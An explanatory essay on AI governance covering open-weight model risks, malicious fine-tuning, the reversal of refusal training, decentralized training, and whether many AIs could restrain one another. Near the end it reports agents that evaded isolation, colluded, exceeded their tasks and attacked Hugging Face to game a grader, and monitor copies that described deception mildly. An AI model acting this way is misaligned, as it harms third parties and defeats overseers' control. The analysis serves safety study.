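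Even a temporary delay can help. Suppose a dangerous capability becomes public two years before a good defense is ready, and each month in between carries a 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. If central control delays the capability by one year but the defense still arrives on time, the risk falls to about 11%. If that control also delays the defense by a year, because the people working on it can't use the best models, the risk stays at 21%.

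One country could not provide this control by merging its own AI companies, because other countries would still be developing AGI. A worldwide project would need global governance that he thought governments would struggle to create in time. He noted that one superpower could also provide the control in principle, if it became dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. Its rivals would have strong reason to resist, so the attempt could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

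Global governance would also not require a single developer. Bostrom's remedies concern the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. An international inspectorate that could halt a dangerous training run, or monitor DNA orders, would have this power even if fifty companies in ten countries built AI. Inspectors would have more to watch than if there were a single project, but they would be independent of the developers. A single project could also draw a black ball by itself, since its AGI would keep inventing things.

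### Whether the controller would be a comparable danger

Bostrom gave several reasons to fear his own remedies. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to force unusual people to conform. A world government, like any singleton, would be a single point of failure. He also noted that rulers who no longer depended on their people would have fewer practical reasons not to kill them, though automation would also make it cheap to keep everyone comfortable. The argument that AGI could lead to permanent tyranny thus also applies to a world government created to protect people.

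Bostrom called a surveillance system that is built but not used "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody might turn the key. He argued, however, that a system built carefully in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse one that governments would otherwise build in a panic. This argument would be strong if the panic were certain to come. He also acknowledged that even a well-run system might inspire other countries to build surveillance without the same democratic safeguards. Brewer concluded that worldwide surveillance was not a good idea as things stood, and Hanson warned against relying too heavily on governance to guard against extreme scenarios.

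The comparison also depends on what counts as devastation. Bostrom set the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output for over a decade. That would be worse than anything in modern history, but people could recover from it, unlike permanent tyranny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable and that central control would prevent half of the resulting disasters. Control then lowers the risk of devastation by 5 percentage points. If permanent tyranny is ten times as bad as a recoverable disaster, control is worth having only if it adds less than half a point to the risk of tyranny. If the disasters would cause extinction, and tyranny is equally bad, it can add up to 5 points. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to justify a central AGI project therefore has to say which kind of disaster the project would prevent.

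As a safeguard, Bostrom proposed designing the system so that several independent parties must agree before it operates and each sees only the information it needs. This would make abuse harder, just as dividing the key to an AGI among three governments would. But he also thought that an emergency might leave only hours or days to act. Keyholders who investigate each request properly may respond too late, but if they approve requests within minutes, they are a weak check on a controller who invents an emergency.

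## What the spread of open-weight models has shown

If a model's weights are on the internet, people can run it without asking anyone, so keyholders have no chance to refuse. Developers have been publishing the weights of capable language models since 2023, and the results are the closest thing so far to a real test of what happens when powerful AI spreads.

None of these open-weight models is an AGI, so their history is better evidence about misuse than about loss of control or permanent tyranny. Publication has also spread the models much more widely than the ability to make them, since many thousands of people and companies now hold models that a handful of firms trained. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on why American companies have come to depend on Chinese open-weight models. According to data from OpenRouter, a service that directs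 requests to different AI models, open-weight models accounted for 60% of its American usage in August 2026, and most of them were Chinese. The share elsewhere may be lower because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, but the figure also leaves out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model, but everyone who has already downloaded it keeps a working copy and can pass it on. For example, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and about a week later the weights were circulating on a file-sharing network. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines.

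A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish it later, but publishing it can't be undone. Waiting can therefore be better even when publishing looks worthwhile. Suppose a developer believes publishing has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 50. Publishing now has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If six months of supervised use would show which outcome to expect but reduce the benefit by a fifth, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because the developer would publish only in the good case. This depends on the six months being informative, and supervised customers may never try what an attacker would.

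Publication also removes most of the safeguards. Companies that run their own models can monitor use, screen requests with separate programs called classifiers, and ban people. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, none of these measures can be applied universally once the weights are public. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It usually leaves the model's knowledge intact, so someone who has the weights can often reverse it with further training. AISI met few refusals when it tested recent open models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can sometimes remove safeguards from a closed model too, if its developer lets them fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples.

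If users can undo a model's refusals, its developer might instead leave out the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes doing this by filtering the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, and presents it as a safeguard that resists tampering. An attacker would then have to put the knowledge back, which is harder than making a model willing to share what it already knows. Anyone who has the missing documents could still train the model on them or supply them along with a question. Filtering also suits dangerous pathogens better than software security, because a model can be useful without knowing much about such pathogens, but one that writes good software will know a lot about how software fails. A very capable model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself.

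Safety researchers worry that released weights can't be recalled, but this permanence is also one of the main attractions of open weights. AISI notes that when people run a model themselves, the provider can't alter or withdraw it and the users' data stays private. It adds that some safety research is impossible without the weights. People who fear a government takeover have a further reason to want models they can run themselves, because the government couldn't cut off its opponents' access by pressuring one company. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, though they doubt that publishing weights will do much to reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies.

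### Asking for evidence of marginal risk

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to publish, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. The dangers it discussed included disinformation, targeted scam emails, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

Kapoor and colleagues replied a few months later that all of these existed before open models, and that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. They assessed seven studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. They found that Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks did not describe the existing risk, give evidence that open models add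 to it, or state the uncertainties. They said this did not make the analysis wrong, only insufficient to show a higher risk.

The two groups disagree mostly about who has to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues are right to demand a baseline, because nearly any technology looks dangerous without one. But Seger and colleagues were worried about models that did not exist yet, and nobody can collect evidence that people misuse an ability no model has had. Asking for such evidence before restricting a release is reasonable when a mistake can be reversed, but much less so when it is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks, can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over.

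The baseline can also rise with each release. If each developer compares its model with the best one already published, every release may look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 10% over the previous level, together they multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with no AI at all, would reveal the increase.

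### The six steps applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues worked through their own framework for automated vulnerability detection, in which attackers use a model to find flaws in software. Their answers in February 2024 were these:

| Step | Answer for automated vulnerability detection |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to search for flaws |
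| Describe the risk without open models | An attacker needs only one flaw, and well-funded attackers already have automated tools |
| Describe the existing defenses | Several layers of protection, scanning by the defenders themselves, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
| Judge how easily people can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use models too, and can see more of their own systems than attackers can |
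| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't greatly change the balance |

An earlier conclusion that open-weight models added little risk now looks dated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research institute's work, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes before users received the updates containing them. The model succeeded on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because researchers ran the test, it shows what attackers could do rather than what they have done. Closed models might manage it as well, but their developers would have a chance to notice and block the user.

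The last two answers depend on time. Defenders have better tools than the public only until an open model catches up, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws found by Anthropic's scans suggests that many defenders cannot make good use of that time. The 2024 conclusion was reasonable given the evidence then. By late 2026 it probably still held for software whose owners install fixes within days, but not for software whose owners take months.

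The same framework gave the opposite result for nonconsensual sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk, because users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, the models could run on a laptop, and victims had already suffered. The framework can therefore count against openness. But the evidence came after the release, when nobody could remove the models, and the remaining remedies were to act against people distributing the images or the adapted models. A society can survive learning about this harm too late, terrible as it is for the victims, but it might not survive learning about an engineered pandemic in the same way.

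### What the biology experiments measured

The best experiment on that danger took place in a laboratory near Boston in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus.

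One study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from. All of the models were closed, but the companies' safety classifiers were switched off, which makes the models a reasonable stand-in for open ones without safeguards.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to be meaningful, and there is no sign that AI enabled novices to complete all three tasks.

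The trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect either, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. At success rates as low as the actual ones, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The smaller measurements tended to favor the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that stage. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

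The participants' difficulties help explain the modest result. The models often gave wrong answers when asked to choose DNA fragments and materials, and a novice can't easily spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did no better. These obstacles might shrink as models improve, users gain practice, or machines take over more laboratory work. But the work may also have been easier than a real attack, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to complete the whole process.

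AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan. That is compatible with this trial, because writing a plan takes less skill than carrying it out. Open models have since matched the ones Hong and colleagues tested, at least in general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5, which participants received partway through the trial, scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. So the trial is decent evidence about the models that anyone can now download, and weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026 or the open models that will follow them.

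### A developer attacks its own model

Trials with honest students don't include anyone trying to do harm, so OpenAI took another approach before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe "malicious fine-tuning", in which they trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges to make it as dangerous as they could. They then compared it with other models.

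Even after this, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below the "High" danger level in its safety policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

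OpenAI's study is a better test than asking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals. OpenAI's researchers also had skills and equipment that few attackers could match. The study's two main weaknesses are that OpenAI was judging its own product and that it compared the model with existing open models, a baseline that shifts as new ones are released. An attacker also has years to improve a published model, with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

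### How long open models take to catch up

If open models quickly match closed ones, keeping the best models closed buys little time. Several groups have measured the delay:

| Published | Measured by | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | General ability, from other groups' data | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
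| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the source of the December figure, found that the delay had shrunk over the previous two years. In July, AISI found that the delay for hacking had also shrunk, from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The October figure, the newest, puts GLM-5.3 a little further behind on average, but the methods differ, so it doesn't show that the delay is growing again. On every measure in the last two years, the delay has been between three and ten months.

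AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February. On imitation company networks, which require a long chain of actions, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks. A long attempt on a network also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 for the comparable Anthropic models.

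Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured delay of four months would then be nearly eight. The post cautions that private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly, which would lower their scores.

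The delay also depends on what counts as catching up. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights that month. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the 32-step attack on an imitation company network in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts and reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting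 any of these attacks.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion about the earlier model, GLM-5.2. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. When progress is fast, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. If the length of hacking task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can handle tasks just over half as long as the leading models can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

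Whether that interval is long enough depends on the defense. Four to seven months is enough time to write and install most software patches, if somebody does the work. But Covid-19 vaccines took a year, and nobody would begin a new vaccine just because a closed AI had learned something about a pathogen. AISI calls the interval a short window for cyber defenders to prepare. Its tests covered only hacking, so it makes no claim about other dangers.

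### Training without one big data centre

Someone with enough computing power still has to train open models, so governments could use large data centres as a chokepoint for these models too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies two developments that could make this less effective: large companies may spread a training run over several distant sites, and volunteers and small firms may train a model together over the internet.

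The first problem is the less serious one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run using 10 gigawatts, the output of ten large nuclear reactors, across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Each site would still be huge, so a regulator could find it. But rules would have to count the computing power of the whole run, or a company could stay under a limit by dividing the work among the sites.

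Training over the internet is much harder because the machines have to exchange so much data. Training corrects a model's weights slightly after each batch of examples, and in the usual method every machine has to share its corrections with the others each time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take some 5,000 years.

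Researchers have found several ways to cut this down:

- Each machine can make many corrections by itself before sharing. In a method called DiLoCo, machines can work alone for up to 500 steps, which reduces the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.
- Machines can send less precise numbers, or only the most important corrections, and add what they left out to a later message.
- The developers can divide the model itself among the machines, so that a home computer never has to hold all of it.
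- In reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at problems, scattered machines can produce the attempts while a smaller group updates the weights.

The company Prime Intellect used the first two methods to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes sharing results. Prime Intellect later used the last method for INTELLECT-2, where more than 800 machines helped to improve an existing open model. With these methods, going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 groups might need six times as much computing power as it would in a single data centre.

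The largest training runs conducted over the internet by the end of 2025 used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Their computing power had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks it probably won't catch up this decade because, although the techniques look good enough, the projects would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware.

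Two precedents suggest how much computing power decentralized AI training might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was the largest volunteer computing project ever. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, own equipment worth about $30 billion. AI hardware bought for the same amount could train a model at today's frontier. Nobody has found a way to pay contributors to AI training as reliably as Bitcoin pays its miners, so the Folding@home figure seems the safer guide.

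A government that watches only large data centres could therefore control frontier training for some years, but not training at the level of the frontier a few years ago. Training at that level may still produce capable models, because developers need less and less computing power to reach a given ability. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and that Grok 4, released the previous July, took 5 × 10²⁶, about 86 times as many. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and part of the saving may come from copying ideas and learning from other models' outputs, which the first developer to reach a given ability can't do. Still, a project the size of Folding@home would have about 3.4 times the computing power that Kimi K2.5 used, or a little over half as much after a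 sixfold loss to slow connections.

Publishing weights further weakens computing power as a chokepoint. People who start from a finished model, as with INTELLECT-2, need only enough computing power to adapt it, so limits on large training runs would not stop them. Limits on computing power can delay the spread of an ability and affect who has it first, but they can't keep it rare once a developer with enough hardware publishes a model that has it.

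### What governments did about open weights

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) therefore argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments mostly have not tried to stop publication.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and its report in July 2024 recommended watching for dangers rather than restricting releases. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that a new voluntary White House framework would review certain closed frontier models for hacking risk but reportedly did not cover open ones. If so, the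 framework left out the models with the weakest safeguards, though those models were also several months behind the closed ones.

By the autumn, the American argument was mostly about China. The congressional report that Uren describes found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of use. It recommended that the United States build up its own open models, control chips, and stop foreign developers from training on American models' outputs. Uren found its account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed exempting leading companies from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight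 AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers in December to protect access to open models, citing their lower cost.

These proposals treat open weights mainly as a market that America could lose, which gives it a reason to publish stronger models regardless of how much they raise the risk of misuse. The Manhattan Institute's plan is the most careful because it makes release depend on an evaluation. But it also aims for American models strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, and it acknowledges that few models may be both strong enough and safe enough.

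The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than that to train, so the threshold now misses some very capable models unless regulators designate them individually.

China, which supplies most of the leading open models, has considered restricting them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reported in October that draft rules would control the export of advanced models that used 10²⁶ calculations in training, have at least two trillion weights, or rank among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services online. The consultation ran until November 15. If the final rules require a licence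 to publish such weights, people abroad could use China's best models but not download them, and the worldwide supply of strong open models would depend on decisions in Beijing. People would keep the millions of copies they have already downloaded, but those copies don't improve by themselves.

Safety researchers have asked for something narrower than a ban. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, with which Goertzel argued in 2010. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, he questioned whether models that could help someone build an unprecedentedly powerful biological weapon should be open. He added that "we should open source all the ones we can" that do not carry such risks. The Manhattan Institute takes a similar position from a very different political starting point. Both would have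 to decide which models are too dangerous to open, and who makes that decision.

### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No catastrophe is known to have resulted from an open-weight model. This is evidence against predictions that the models of 2023 or 2024 would cause one, and it is consistent with the trial of novices, in which people mostly failed even with better models.

The absence of a catastrophe from open-weight models over four years is weak evidence about how high the yearly risk is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe each year was either 1% or 10%. The chance of four years without one would be 96% at the lower risk and 66% at the higher. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 2023 should now put about 59% on the lower figure, up from 50%.

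Even that calculation is generous, because the risk was not the same in every year. For most of those years, the available models could not have done much harm. An open model able to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, even once in ten attempts, appeared only in mid-2026. The lack of a catastrophe so far is evidence only about the weights already published. Each more capable release brings a new risk, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterward. Attackers also take time to adopt new tools, so a published model may be most dangerous a year or two after its release, once people have built better tools around it.

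The lack of reports of smaller attacks is even weaker evidence, because developers can't see how people use a downloaded model. A criminal who used one to find a flaw might leave no sign that AI was involved. People would notice a catastrophe, but they might not be able to tell what caused it.

Some of the experience favors openness. The best-known AI attack of 2026, the one on Hugging Face in July, came from closed models that OpenAI was testing, so keeping weights private did not keep the models contained. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face has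 skilled engineers and its own computers, so its successful defense is useful evidence about similar companies but very little evidence about hospitals that have neither.

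## Whether many AIs would keep one another in check

Hugging Face used one company's AI model to help defend itself against another company's AI agents. Advocates of decentralization hope for this kind of defense on a larger scale, claiming that if many people hold AIs of comparable ability, the other AIs will contain any one that turns harmful. Musk and Altman made a similar argument when they founded OpenAI, though they were mostly concerned with malicious owners. The claim is more ambitious when it also covers AIs that have escaped everyone's control, because it then implies that having many AGIs would offer some safety even if nobody had learned to align them.

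### AIs as a new kind of institution

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann give the fullest statement of the claim in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written in about 2017. Two of them worked at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies nanotechnology and other powerful technologies. They begin by arguing that people already live among superintelligences. Corporations and states can do things that no individual could, and they may pursue ends that most people don't share. Civilization contains many such institutions and has largely survived their rivalry. It has no single goal and grows mostly through voluntary exchanges from which both sides expect to gain, so it tends, imperfectly, to change in ways that help some people without harming others.

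Peterson and colleagues therefore want people to add AGIs to this arrangement instead of replacing it with one perfectly designed AGI. Designing a perfect AGI would require working out what humanity really wants, which philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. The alternative follows the US Constitution, whose framers had to build a powerful institution out of people they couldn't trust. The framers set offices with different interests against one another and accepted slower government in return. They mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, and Peterson and colleagues recommend the same modest aim for AGI. They quote the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1986 that "AI systems can control AI systems".

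Unlike many advocates of open AGI, they agree with Bostrom that a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one. They reply that if the builders of the first AGI can control it well enough to give it a good goal, they can also stop it from taking over the world and help many parties deploy AGIs at the same time. This is a good answer to someone who plans to build a benevolent singleton, but it does not help if the builders can't control the first AGI at all.

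The comparison with institutions is also weaker than it looks, because corporations and states are made of people, who can refuse orders and can't be quickly copied in large numbers. Civilization's long record is good evidence that it can cope with large groups of people, but it has never had to cope with AGIs. Peterson and colleagues concede part of this, noting that the framers of the Constitution knew a lot about human nature and political history, while designers of AGI have less to go on.

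Hanson made a related argument in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He thought it mattered more that robots and people live under the same law, one that keeps the peace and lets everyone trade, than that robots share human values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care about low prices and protection from thieves, and probably wouldn't check how the locals answer surveys about their values. But workers have a reason to respect retired people's property, since they expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. Hanson's defenders can answer that AIs would need the law to protect them from one another, and that seizing people's property would weaken the law for everyone. This is plausible as long as the AIs can't easily write a new law that leaves people out.

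Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly made a blunter version of this argument in 2023. He said that if a malicious person could build an evil AGI, larger and better-funded groups could build specialized AIs, a kind of AGI police, to take it down. The defending AIs in his version need only one skill, but his argument depends just as much on their obedience.

All these versions share four premises:

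- The AIs have different flaws, so they won't all go wrong together.
- They don't cooperate with one another against people.
- No AI or alliance of AIs becomes strong enough to defeat the rest.
- Enough of the strong AIs stay loyal to people, since AIs can be hostile to each other without caring about anyone else.

Whether AIs can restrain one another matters a great deal because adding AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is dangerous. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw. With ten AIs and independent flaws, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the safe AIs can always contain the dangerous ones when they outnumber them, a disaster requires at least five dangerous AIs, which has a probability of about 0.16%. So a disaster is about sixty times less likely with ten AIs than with one if the restraint works, but more than six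 times as likely if a single dangerous AI is enough to cause it.

### AIs with the same flaws

Bostrom objected in 2017 that if the AIs are copies or slight modifications of one template, they may all have the same flaw. In the example, ten copies of one AI would have a 10% chance of disaster, the same as a single AI. Even if there were only a 20% chance that the ten shared all their flaws, and their flaws were otherwise independent, the risk would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.16%, or about 2.1%, which is thirteen times the risk with fully independent flaws.

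Openness may make this problem worse. Bostrom pointed out that developers have less reason to invent their own code and algorithms when they can all use the same public ones. Open-weight models make AI systems even more alike, because thousands of companies can build products on one set of weights and inherit whatever its developer put there, including a hidden loyalty.

Models from separate companies are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there were four possible answers and the models picked wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models, which would matter most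 for keeping other AIs in check, tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. Models could share wrong answers on a test without sharing dangerous goals, though similar data and training methods could plausibly produce both.

Shared flaws are also hard to notice. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research nonprofit, points out that when several agents built on one model fail together, the failure looks like agreement. An unusual case or a malicious instruction can lead them all to the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and a person supervising them sees what look like independent checks that all passed. The argument is about agents inside one organization, but it also applies to a country whose banks, courts and army each ask a separate copy of the same model whether something is wrong.

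### Agents that cooperated

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far about whether AIs cooperate when nobody wants them to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in early July to test how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated grader would score their tests, so that they could trick it.

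Each agent had its own task, and few gained anything directly by helping the others. Many helped anyway, and some ruined their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely changed what they did. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack.

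About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had not released. They had separate tasks and plenty of opportunity to object, yet they behaved like a team. This is strong evidence that copies of one model would not keep one another in check. A million copies of one AGI might therefore act more like one actor than a million separate ones, even if each had a different owner.

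The incident is weaker evidence that different models would cooperate. The other 5% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and they joined in, but OpenAI had trained both models. Nobody had told any of the agents to guard against the others. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain their behavior, though METR did not look into it. AIs from rival companies might not have cooperated if their owners had told them to watch for attacks.

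Hugging Face's defense is a small piece of evidence on the other side, but it's hard to say how much it achieved. METR reports that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons it couldn't determine, and that Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

METR's investigation was also a test of whether one AI can check others. The records were so long that METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. These copies often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and one described an agent's deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. METR found no case of the copies lying but could not rule it out. A model from another developer might have judged the agents more harshly, which is a practical reason to have several developers even if the rest of the mutual-restraint argument fails.

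Different AIs could also cooperate for reasons of their own. Bostrom suggested that advanced AIs might coordinate in ways that people can't. For example, two AIs that could inspect each other's code might be able to trust each other's promises. They might then cooperate even if their owners were competing.

### Keeping the balance

Even AIs that distrust each other can keep one another in check only if they stay roughly equal in power. Peterson and colleagues expect AGI to bring extraordinary economic growth, and cite Hanson's description of an economy that doubles in weeks. Growth that fast would magnify small differences in growth rates. If two groups of AIs started with equal resources, and one doubled them every four weeks while the other took five, the first would have about six times as much as the second after a year. Trade and copying could narrow the gap, as they do between countries,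 but they would have to work much faster than they do now.

Bostrom doubted that anyone could be confident a balance of power among AIs would last. He compared it to seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities that hope to survive by siding with a winning coalition. Some principalities survived for centuries, but others lost their independence when the great powers made a deal or their protector lost a war.

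Bostrom also described the conditions under which many AIs would make people safer. AIs from different developers would have different goals, none could seize control alone or in a coalition, and they would compete for customers and investors by offering people good terms, as companies do. People would gain because every AI would need their business. But he thought this arrangement might not last long without a state stronger than any of the AIs that could regulate them and enforce the law.

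Peterson and colleagues also rely on a powerful enforcer, at least for advanced nanotechnology. They propose an openly designed network of automatic watchers, spread among many parties, that would monitor one another and act at once against any that misbehaved. They say this network would create "an effective monopoly of force". Many people would take part in it, but it would come close to being a singleton. All parties would also have to deploy it at the same moment, because a side that finished first might attack before the others were ready, and fear of such an attack would give each side a reason to strike early. They saw "no simple answer" to this problem.

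For AGI, their plan depends on secure computers, because AIs that can break into one another's systems can't keep a stable balance. They argue that secure computers are possible in principle, because if a mathematical proof shows that a program can't do certain things, no attacker can make it do them, however intelligent the attacker is. Programmers have already produced such a proof for seL4, an operating system core that also withstood a test by professional hackers.

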